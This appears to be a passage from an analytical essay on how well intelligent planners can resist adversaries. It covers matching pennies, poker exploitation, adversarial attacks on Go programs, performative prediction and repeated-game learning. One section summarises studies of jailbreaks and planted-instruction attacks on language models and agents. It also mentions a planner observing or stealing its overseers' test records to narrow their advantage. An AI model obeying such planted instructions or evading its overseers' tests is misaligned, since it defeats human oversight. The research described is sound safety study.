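A planner who always chooses heads loses every round to an opponent who knows this. The planner can protect itself with a mixed strategy, which means choosing between options at random with fixed probabilities. If the planner chooses heads with probability *h*, it earns an average of 2*h* − 1 a round against an opponent who plays heads and 1 − 2*h* against one who plays tails. One of these is negative unless *h* is ½, in which case both are 0.

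The minimax value of a game is the most that a planner can guarantee itself on average against an opponent who knows the probability of each of the planner's options but not which one it will draw. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two players, finitely many options and exactly opposed interests has such a value, and that the opponent can hold the planner to it. In matching pennies the value is 0, and the opponent holds the planner to it by tossing a fair coin. Even a perfect model of the opponent's mind doesn't then raise the planner's average, because the opponent doesn't know its own choice until the coin lands.

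A planner who could see the coin before choosing would win 1 every round. The robustness penalty is therefore 1 per round, and better models do not change it while the coin stays hidden.

Intelligence does help a planner find the right probabilities. Suppose a match on heads pays 3 instead of 1. A planner who tosses a fair coin can guarantee an average of only 0 a round, because the opponent can always play tails. A planner who chooses heads a third of the time earns an average of ⅓ a round against any opponent. In a real conflict, the planner must also work out the options and stakes, which may take great skill.

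### The price of playing safe

Most opponents don't randomise evenly between heads and tails. Against someone who plays heads 60 per cent of the time, a planner who always chooses heads wins six rounds in ten on average and earns 0.2 a round. But the planner loses 1 a round if the opponent notices and switches to tails. Tossing a coin avoids that risk but gives up the 0.2.

If the planner can learn to predict the opponent 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because the choices follow a subtle pattern, it can earn 0.4 a round. Full safety then means giving up twice as much as it did at 60 per cent. The most the planner can lose is still 1 a round, so the better model also makes the gamble more attractive. Following the prediction yields a gain on average if the chance that the opponent has switched to the worst response is below one in six at 60 per cent accuracy, or below two in seven at 70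 per cent.

The results on linear systems support the opposite conclusion, because a good enough model of such a system makes the nominal plan safe. In matching pennies, however, the opponent can still play either heads or tails next, even after a series of correct predictions.

The opponent may even be showing the habit deliberately to mislead the planner. An opponent who plays heads 60 per cent of the time for ten rounds loses an average of 2 in total to a planner who always chooses heads. If the next round has a stake of 20, the opponent can play tails and win 20, which is ten times that average loss.

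### How badly people randomise

People who expect planners to avoid the penalty can reply that humans are bad at choosing randomly. In *Mind Reader*, Satat notes that two players who both choose at random have equal chances of winning, but that people find it extremely hard to produce random sequences.

Engineers at Bell Labs put this to use in the 1950s. D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine out of telephone relays that played matching pennies against people, and described it in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956). The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53 per cent. Luck would almost never produce so large a lead over that many rounds, but at stakes of 1 the machine's gain averaged less than 0.07 a round.

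Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine. It sorted recent play into eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether that next choice won or lost. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon's remark that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's method of play than to von Neumann's. In Poe's story *The Purloined Letter*, a schoolboy wins at a similar game by judging how clever each opponent is. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) invites readers to play against a version of the machine and describes it as very difficult to beat.

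Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's, but it could be exploited too. Shannon calculated that a perfect opponent could beat it three rounds to one by tracking everything in the machine's memory, letting it learn a pattern and then breaking the pattern. He thought this was too much calculation for a person to do mentally. A more recent program, which also modelled how its opponents reasoned, beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

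Any of those volunteers could have held the program to an average of zero by tossing a coin. Similarly, tax authorities choose some audits at random, and navies can draw patrol routes by lot. Fixed rules also help if they work even when the opponent knows them. For example, a fraudster who can predict exactly what one clerk will do still cannot move the money if the bank requires a second signature from another office.

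These defences work only when people know they are in a contest, can see their options and obey the result of the coin toss or draw. An officer who draws again whenever the lot picks an awkward route brings the pattern back. A capable planner could therefore gain most from people who do not realise that anyone is predicting them. Once they realise, a simple precaution can remove much of the planner's advantage.

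### Exploitation within limits

A planner can compromise between complete safety and complete trust in its model. In matching pennies, choosing heads 75 per cent of the time halves both the gain and the possible loss compared with always choosing heads, but poker allows a much better compromise.

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) studied a two-player form of Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. They watched an existing program play, usually for five million hands, and built a model from how often it took each action. Then they calculated the best response to that model.

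They also tried a strategy they called a restricted Nash response. The planner assumes an opponent who must follow the model with probability *p* on each hand and may otherwise do anything. It then solves this game for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. When *p* is 0, the result is ordinary safe play, and when *p* is 1, it is the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues set *p* so that even a perfect opponent could win only about 100 a hand more than it could against safe play.

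One of the programs, A60, was an earlier failed experiment with serious weaknesses. The strategies built to beat it did very differently against other programs.

| Strategy | Result against A60 | Average result against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +7 |
| Approximate equilibrium | +93 | +51 |

The best response won more than twenty times as much from A60 as the equilibrium strategy did, but it lost to every other program. Even slight errors in the model reduced winnings. Two of the programs used the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one won 106 from that program, but the best response to the other won only 75 from it. The corresponding restricted Nash responses won 111 and 105.

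Safe play in poker still profits from an opponent's mistakes, which is how the equilibrium strategy won 93 against A60, whereas tossing a fair coin in matching pennies wins nothing on average against any opponent. Poker also has so many separate decisions that a planner can exploit the opponent's worst habits while leaving little of its own play open to exploitation. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent greatly reduced what a perfect opponent could win. In matching pennies, the same method makes the planner switch abruptly from tossing a coin to always making the same choice. If the model predicts that the opponent will choose heads 60 per cent of the time, the planner switches to always choosing heads once its trust in the model passes five in six.

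Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, showed that a planner can exploit an opponent without risking less than the value of the game, provided the opponent makes mistakes that lose money even against safe play. If such mistakes have already given the planner an expected surplus of 3, it can adopt a strategy that might lose up to 3 and still be sure of the game's value overall. The planner must count only what the mistakes were worth on average, because winnings from lucky cards do not make the riskier strategy safe. Matching pennies offers no such surplus, since no choice loses money on average against a fair coin.

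These guarantees assume that the planner knows a safe strategy to return to. In a large game it knows only an approximation of one. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) extends the method to this case and tests it on simplified poker. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that limits on computation can leave a planner's strategy open to exploitation even if the planner never tries to exploit anyone.

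### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would need no mixed strategy and have no weakness to exploit. Go programs also train on millions of games against themselves, and the best far outplay any human. If greater ability were enough to make a player robust, these programs should be robust.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo. Their program won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

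More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82 per cent of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72 per cent when it searched ten million. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker was a weak Go player, and amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

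Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance against such an opponent. A model that misjudges one position in a million will rarely encounter it in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about the error can try to reach that position in every game. Intelligence may reduce model error on average, as the second step of the escape argument claims, and still leave the errors that matter most in a contest.

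KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences.

1. KataGo's developers had continued training it on positions from known attacks. A new attacker won up to 92 per cent of games, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence.
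2. The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program beat nearly all the attackers it had already met, but a new one won 90 per cent of games, using 26 per cent as much computing as the defended program's training.
3. They built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. An attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

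These weaknesses are errors in a model that a better training method might remove, so the results do not establish a permanent minimum for the penalty. But the experiments are strong evidence that a model can be very capable and still have large, easily found weaknesses, at least when the attacker can practise against a copy that does not change.

### Size, reasoning time and resistance to attack

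Language models face opponents who write text to make them break their instructions. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. When the models judged film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was more vulnerable than another that was one-fiftieth its size. Size made no clear difference on a third task.

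Training on examples of attacks worked much more reliably. On several tasks it cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent in five rounds, and larger models needed fewer examples. For a model of any given size, however, if the defender doubled its computing, attackers could offset this by less than doubling theirs. Howe and colleagues found that the attackers' advantage narrowed as models grew, and suggest that defenders might eventually overtake them.

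Other studies of model size also disagree. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models and found that, among those that could do the task, models with more capacity tended to withstand larger disturbances to their input. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the middle-sized of three text-scoring models was generally the hardest to fool, and one kind of attack worked better as size increased.

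Time to reason has a clearer effect under some conditions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models think for longer without training them against the attacks. The attackers' success rate fell when the rules were unambiguous, and in many cases it approached zero. Extra thinking did not stop attackers from exploiting vague rules with wording that did not clearly break them.

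*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains in 12 openly available models. One model ignored instructions planted in its input about 35 per cent of the time when it could reason for 100 tokens (fragments of words), and about 75 per cent of the time when it could reason for 16,000.

The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could see the reasoning. Longer reasoning can improve the final decision but also give an observer more to use against it. For another model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of unsafe text fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent over the same range. Wu and colleagues explain that if each token has a chance *q* of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of *L* tokens does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴸ. With *q* at one in ten thousand, this is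 about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000.

Extra reasoning also seems to help some models much more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it improves robustness most in models that are already robust.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition run by the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3 per cent, but attackers could try repeatedly and reuse what worked. When the organisers ran a selection of the successful attacks against 19 models, most of the models broke nearly every rule tested within 10 to 100 attempts. A model's robustness had little connection with its size, its general ability or the time it spent reasoning.

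Results from 2026 do not show steady progress either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried the same two families of attack on three Anthropic models. The success rates were 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent for Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.1. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test that hides instructions in material an agent reads, the average success rate was 19.6 per cent, with 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may resist some attacks only because it cannot do what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that the success rate of attacks sometimes rose at first as a model got more time to think.

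These tests measure whether attackers can make a model break its rules, not how well it plans. Still, a planner with such weaknesses needs protection. Its operators may restrict what it can read, require approval for its actions or run a second system to check it, and each precaution reduces performance somewhat.

### Ignorance, choice and power

An opponent can make a planner worse off in three ways, and only two of them add to the robustness penalty. In the convoy example, suppose an ambush is a loss of 1 for the planner.

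In the first case, the ambusher can reach only the north road, but the planner doesn't know this, so it picks a road by coin toss and loses half its convoys. If it knew, it would always go south and lose none. The penalty of 0.5 comes from ignorance of the opponent's abilities, so scouting or better analysis can remove it. The weaknesses in Go programs also belong here, since the programs did not account for what their opponents could do.

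In the second case, the ambusher can reach either road and chooses by tossing a coin. The penalty is again 0.5, but studying the ambusher no longer helps. The planner could avoid the loss only by learning the result of the toss before the convoy leaves.

In the third case, the ambusher has two teams and covers both roads, so the planner loses every convoy. Losses double, but the robustness penalty falls to zero because a planner who knew exactly where the teams were would also lose every convoy. A powerful opponent can defeat a plan even when the planner faces no uncertainty, so examples of powerful opponents stopping clever planners do not by themselves show that the penalty has a floor.

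A stronger planner can also take options away from its opponent. If it opens ten roads and the ambusher still has one team, choosing a road at random loses one convoy in ten, and the penalty drops from 0.5 to 0.1 with no improvement in prediction. Armour that reduces the damage from an ambush by four-fifths would also lower the penalty to 0.1 with only two roads. A drone that finds the ambusher before the convoy sets out removes the penalty if the ambusher cannot move in time. All of these cost money, and some would alert the opponent.

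The opponent can improve too. With *k* teams on *n* roads, where *k* is smaller than *n*, random choices on both sides lead to a loss of *k*/*n*. If the planner doubles the roads and the ambusher doubles the teams, the loss stays the same. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly models the success of attacks on language models as a function of the gap in ability between attacker and target. Equal progress on both sides leaves that gap unchanged. People who opposed a superintelligent planner might improve by using AI systems of their own, as Barak and Edelman expect, though probably not by as much as the planner.

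Access to the other side may matter as much as ability. The Go attackers were far weaker players than KataGo, but they could practise against an exact copy of it for as long as they liked. People who hold a copy of an AI system can likewise practise against it to find its weaknesses before it acts. The system cannot practise against an exact copy of a government, but it may narrow people's advantage if they let it observe them for long enough or if it steals the records of how they test it.

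## People who react to the prediction or the plan

Most people who disrupt a plan don't intend to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such cases, describes drivers leaving a concert who see that a navigation service predicts a quick journey on a small country road. If many of them take it, the road jams and the prediction turns out wrong.

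A reflexive response is a change in behaviour caused by a prediction or plan. Someone planning to ambush a convoy gains from its losses, so they look for the weakest point in its plan. Drivers who only want to get home may react in ways that either hurt or help the planner. A reaction can help even when it makes the prediction wrong. Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra support. If the support works, those students graduate despite the prediction, which is what the district wanted. Whether the reaction hurts or helps, the planner's data describe how people behaved before it and are now out of date.

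### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped von Neumann found game theory, argued in 1928 that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible. He held that any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). If the forecaster allowed for that change, people could react to the revised forecast too, and so on without end. Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes, who flees by train from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can get off early or stay on, and should do whichever Moriarty does not expect.

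In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose a candidate would win 55 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but she loses 0.4 points for every point a published forecast puts her above 50, because some of her supporters think she is safe and stay at home. A forecast of 55 would then reduce her vote to 53, but a forecast of about 53.6 would reduce it to about 53.6 and so come true.

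The three economists showed that such a forecast always exists if the outcome has fixed bounds and changes continuously with the forecast. A vote share, for example, must be between 0 and 100 percent, so a forecast of 0 is either too low or correct, and a forecast of 100 is either too high or correct. Because the error changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, it must be zero for at least one forecast. Mathematicians call that forecast a fixed point, and it ends Morgenstern's regress.

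*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. The best forecast is ½, which misses by half. A single contrarian who reads the forecast might behave like this. A crowd's behavior seldom jumps this way, because its members change their minds at different forecast values, so a slightly different forecast affects only a few of them.

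There may also be more than one forecast that would come true if people believed it. A bank survives if its depositors believe it is sound and leave their money there, but it fails if they believe it will fail and withdraw their money. A forecaster whom everyone trusted would therefore in effect choose which of these happened.

### Policies that change the behaviour they rely on

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to compare economic policies. The models relied on relationships estimated from past data, such as how much more firms invest when the government gives them a tax credit. Lucas argued that these relationships depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change them, an argument now called the Lucas critique. For example, an unexpected tax credit in a recession may make firms invest at once. But if the government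 offers one in every recession, firms that see a recession coming may put off investing to wait for the credit.

The same thing can happen in the reserve problem. Suppose the agency's records show a need of 80 to 120 units because households have always kept another 20 units of their own. The agency then promises never to fall short, so households stop keeping stocks and the need rises to between 100 and 140 units. Buying 120 units, which was always enough before, now falls short half the time.

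If the agency foresees the reaction, it buys 140 units, 20 more than before. Its robustness penalty is still 20, because a planner that knew the need in advance would also buy 20 more on average. If the agency knows only that households will give up between 0 and 20 units, with every amount equally likely, it must still buy 140, but the average need is now 110, so the penalty is 30. The reaction makes the promise more expensive in both cases, but only the agency's uncertainty about the reaction adds to the penalty. A trial in a few towns might remove most of that uncertainty.

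The Lucas critique therefore applies most strongly to planners who extrapolate from records. A planner who understood why households keep stocks might predict what they would do after a promise nobody had made before. Richens and Everitt proved that a robust agent must have this kind of causal model.

### When retraining settles down

Companies that run predictive models usually deal with changed behaviour by retraining. They fit the model to the newest data, use it, collect the resulting data, and fit it again. This is a kind of replanning, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when it succeeds.

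They describe a model by its parameters, θ. Their central tool, the distribution map *D*(θ), gives the distribution of the data people produce once the model with those parameters is in use. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution is the same for every θ. Retraining sets θₜ₊₁ to the parameters that would have had the smallest average loss on data from *D*(θₜ), where the loss measures how bad a prediction is.

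Three numbers determine whether this process converges.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly people react. If two models differ by an amount *d*, the data they lead to differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
- The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best ones.
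- The smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss.

When the data shift by some amount, the best parameters move by at most β/γ times that amount. Suppose the company replaces one model with another a distance *d* away. The data shift by at most ε*d*, so the best model moves by at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before, and the models converge to a single point. If εβ/γ is ½, ten rounds reduce the distance from that point at least a thousandfold.

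Perdomo and colleagues also proved that all of these conditions are needed to guarantee that retraining settles. If ε is γ/β or more, there are cases in which it never does. If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail even when people hardly react, because a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one extreme to the other.

The theorem does not give the value of ε for any real population. When Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on loan applications, they used real credit records but had to assume how applicants would react.

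### An example with one number

Suppose an outcome equals 10 plus *s* times the forecast. If *s* is positive, a higher forecast raises the outcome, as when a forecast of high demand for a medicine makes people stock up. If *s* is negative, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as when drivers avoid a road because of a predicted delay. A planner who retrains uses the last outcome as the next forecast. The table shows two such planners who both start with a forecast of 5.

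| Round | Forecast if *s* = 0.5 | Forecast if *s* = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 3.4 |

With *s* at 0.5, the error halves each round and the forecast settles at 20. With *s* at −1.2, the forecast alternates above and below the correct value, and the error grows by a fifth each round. This fits the theorem, because γ and β are both 2 when the loss is the squared error, so retraining converges only if the absolute value of *s* is below 1.

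A planner who knows *s* can solve for the forecast that equals its own outcome, 10/(1 − *s*), and publish it without retraining. When *s* is −1.2, this forecast is about 4.5. The convergence condition therefore restricts only planners that react to each outcome without modeling how their forecast affected it.

The planner also doesn't have to know *s* beforehand. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that in cases like this one two rounds of retraining are enough to find it. The forecast in the table first fell by 1, from 5 to 4, and then rose by 1.2, to 5.2. Dividing the second change by the first gives *s* = −1.2. The planner can then work out that the constant is 10 and go directly to a forecast of 4.5.

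This calculation assumes that the reaction stays the same and that nothing else disturbs the outcome. If the constant rose from 10 to 11 between the two rounds, the third forecast would be 6.2 and the planner would estimate *s* as −2.2. Noise causes similar errors when the planner barely changes its forecast. A planner may therefore have to publish a forecast it knows to be wrong to learn how people react, which is another case of an experiment with a drawback.

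Hardt also found that the planner can make the forecasts converge by scaling each new one down. When *s* is −1.2, dividing by 1.5 each time is enough, although the forecasts settle at 3.7. More generally, he proves that if part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, does not depend on the model, then retraining with enough scaling down converges to a fixed multiple of that part, even when the model's own influence is far stronger. A planner that knows *s* can correct for the scaling unless *s* is exactly 1. In that case the outcome is always 10 above the forecast, so no forecast is right. The 1954 result does not apply because the outcome has no upper bound.

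People who react slowly make convergence harder. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study populations whose behaviour depends on its own past as well as on the current model. In one of their examples, each outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the forecast. Retraining then converges only if ε is below ½, whereas it would converge for ε up to 1 if outcomes didn't depend on the last outcome. If ε is 0.6, each change is 1.2 times the one before. Waiting for behaviour to settle before retraining does not help, because each change is then 1.5 times the one before.

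### Accurate forecasts and convenient ones

Retraining settles on a performatively stable model, which is the best one for the data it brings about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller loss when each is judged on the data it brings about. A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ.

Suppose the planner predicts the chance that a coin lands heads, and the coin's bias towards heads grows with the prediction. If the planner predicts ½ + θ, the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, because the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. But the planner has a smaller average squared error, about 0.183 instead of 0.188, if it predicts 83 per cent, even though the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin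 is easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning and steering. A planner can reduce its error by predicting people's present behaviour better (learning) or by moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict (steering). A video platform does some of both when it shows a video at the top of the page because it expects the visitor to like it. An outside observer may be unable to tell good steering from good forecasting.

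Stable points are much easier to find than optimal ones. A planner can check that a model is stable by seeing whether retraining would change it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check that it is optimal, the planner must know how people would have reacted to every other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the curvature is high and people react weakly, all stable and optimal points lie close together, so retraining ends near the optimum. When people react strongly, a planner may keep using a mediocre stable model because none of its data show that another would do better.

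### What greater capability changes

Much of the uncertainty about a reflexive response is epistemic, so a more intelligent planner should be able to reduce it. It could estimate *s* from fewer observations, or infer it from what it knows about people in similar situations. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a planner who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can run every round of retraining in simulation instead of on real people.

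A planner could also keep its forecasts to itself. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because nobody learns of them. But a planner usually predicts in order to act, and its actions can reveal the prediction. If an agency expects a shortage and fills every warehouse in town, people will notice even if it says nothing.

Greater capability can also make the reaction stronger. Suppose *s* for a navigation service is −2 times the share of drivers who follow its advice. When a tenth of drivers follow it, *s* is −0.2 and the service can ignore the reaction. When six-tenths follow it, *s* is −1.2 and retraining makes the forecasts swing. Good forecasts may therefore attract enough drivers to make the service's old method fail. Records from when few drivers used the service may not show how a majority would behave.

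Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for the extent to which a platform can change its users' behaviour through its predictions. A planner with a lot of this power has more to learn about its own effects but also more ways to steer people, so the power could raise or lower the penalty overall. If people react consistently and the planner can observe them many times, the penalty from their reactions should become small. Observing reactions helps much less when the planner has only one attempt, or when people keep changing how they react because they are studying the planner in turn.

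### Two planners who learn about each other

In that last case *s* is no longer a fixed number. Morgenstern's regress returns in a harder form, because each side tries to predict the other and changes its behaviour as its predictions improve.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that two players who repeatedly play the same game can both learn to predict the course of play. Each player begins with a probability for every strategy the other might be using, updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule, and always chooses the best reply. If each initially gives the other's actual strategy some probability, however small, their predictions become accurate and they approach an equilibrium. Economists call this condition a "grain of truth."

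Each player's strategy depends on what that player believes about the other. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games, if players hold suitably open-minded beliefs and choose best replies to them, each picks a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

In an example from a 1996 draft of the paper, Nachbar supposes that two people playing matching pennies each expect the other to do one of three things: toss a fair coin every time, always play heads, or always play tails. A good reply to these beliefs is to watch the first round and then play the same side forever. The player who wants a match copies the other's first choice, and the player who wants a mismatch plays the opposite. Neither strategy has to be among the three that the players thought possible.

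If both begin with heads, the first player continues with heads and the second switches to tails, so the first loses every round from then on. The first player has seen one head followed only by tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails". By Bayes's rule, the player is therefore certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, even after a thousand tails in a row.

Widening the list of possibilities does not solve the problem. For any fixed plan in matching pennies, there is an opposing plan that beats it in every round. A player who chooses the first plan must be convinced that the opponent won't use the second, yet the second may be just as simple, perhaps the same rule with heads and tails exchanged. Nachbar's theorem shows that if the players' beliefs treat such plans alike, it is impossible for both players to be able to predict every plan on the list and also find a best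 reply on it. In matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are. Nachbar extended the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out a failure of prediction. Norman (2022) is more optimistic. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, he argues that players only need to be able to learn the strategies worth playing, and that this is possible in an important class of games, including those in which both sides gain by coordinating. For example, two drivers who want to pass each other safely can learn to keep to the same side of the road.

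### When neither side knows what the other wants

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. Its example is a game of matching pennies played for prizes. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, a milk shake. If their choices differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

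Predicting well here means knowing roughly how likely the other player is to choose heads next time. The following argument applies to players who care only about the current round.

1. A player who prefers one option, given a prediction of the other's choice, plays that option for certain.
2. If both do so and both predict well, each expects the other's choice with near certainty.
3. But in matching pennies one of them would then want to switch. So at least one player must be choosing at random.
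4. A player who always takes the better option chooses at random only if the two options are worth exactly the same. That requires the values of the prizes to satisfy an exact equation, and if chance determined the players' tastes, the probability of this is zero.

The full theorem allows for players who plan ahead. It covers two-player games with almost exactly opposed interests, in which every equilibrium requires both players to choose randomly among all their options. Each player's payoffs are changed once, before the first round, by small random amounts that only that player knows. Both players are perfectly rational, and they learn about each other only from past choices. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young write in the published abstract that the predicted probability is far from the actual one in "a positive fraction" of rounds,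 so they do not claim that every prediction is bad.

Each of these conditions matters. An outsider could still find regularities. Under some simple learning rules, for example, the long-run share of heads approaches its equilibrium value, although neither player can predict the other's next intention. If a planner found out what its opponent wanted by reading the opponent's documents or questioning its staff, the planner would no longer be learning from past choices alone.

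The assumption of perfect rationality may matter most. Suppose each payoff differs by at most 0.01 from those in ordinary matching pennies. If both players toss fair coins, each predicts the other's probabilities exactly, and neither could gain more than 0.01 a round by playing differently. The impossibility applies to players who will not give up even that much. A player who tosses the coin also limits its average loss to 0.01 a round, as in minimax play, even if it can predict nothing, so mutual unpredictability does not always lead to large losses.

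### Programs that predict each other

The regress is especially clear in computer programs. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that one program can predict another by simulating it, but if the second program is also simulating the first, neither simulation ever finishes. Prediction can also produce a paradox, because a program could query a perfect predictor about its own next action and then do the opposite.

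A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this paradox. A program can query it about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose the contrary program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle's answer implies is less likely. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 half the time and either answer is allowed. The oracle has predicted the program's probabilities correctly, but not its output.

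Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to construct a very large class of strategies. The class contains every strategy a computer program can carry out, as well as the best replies of agents who consider every strategy in the class possible. Earlier examples were tiny. In one, two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma expect each other to cooperate until some round and defect from then on. Adding a strategy as simple as copying the other player's last move puts the best reply outside the class.

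The paper also describes how such agents can fail when they do not know what game they are playing. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads. Each starts with a strong belief that any change of behaviour would lead to a permanent disaster, so neither tries anything else or finds out that the belief is false.

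Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this explore enough to learn, and the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches one. However, the guarantee compares an agent's choices only with the best ones still available to it, so an agent can meet it even if an early experiment has caused lasting damage.

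Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper, which two of them wrote with a third author, did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof that agents approach an equilibrium if they know the game, use Bayes's rule and always choose a best reply. These agents end up playing mixed strategies even though nothing in Bayesian learning requires them to randomise.

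These results do not contradict Foster and Young, because Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian agents know the game, including the payoffs, and the agents that use Thompson sampling in unknown games are not perfectly rational at every step. The results also do not provide a usable method of prediction, because no program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce better and better approximations, but it cannot determine at any point how close they are.

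### Who cannot predict whom

Another limit on prediction requires no assumptions about payoffs. If an opponent in matching pennies always plays whichever side a forecasting method considers less likely, the method's stated probability will be off by at least a half every time. This is true of any forecasting method, so no planner, however intelligent, has one that works against every possible opponent.

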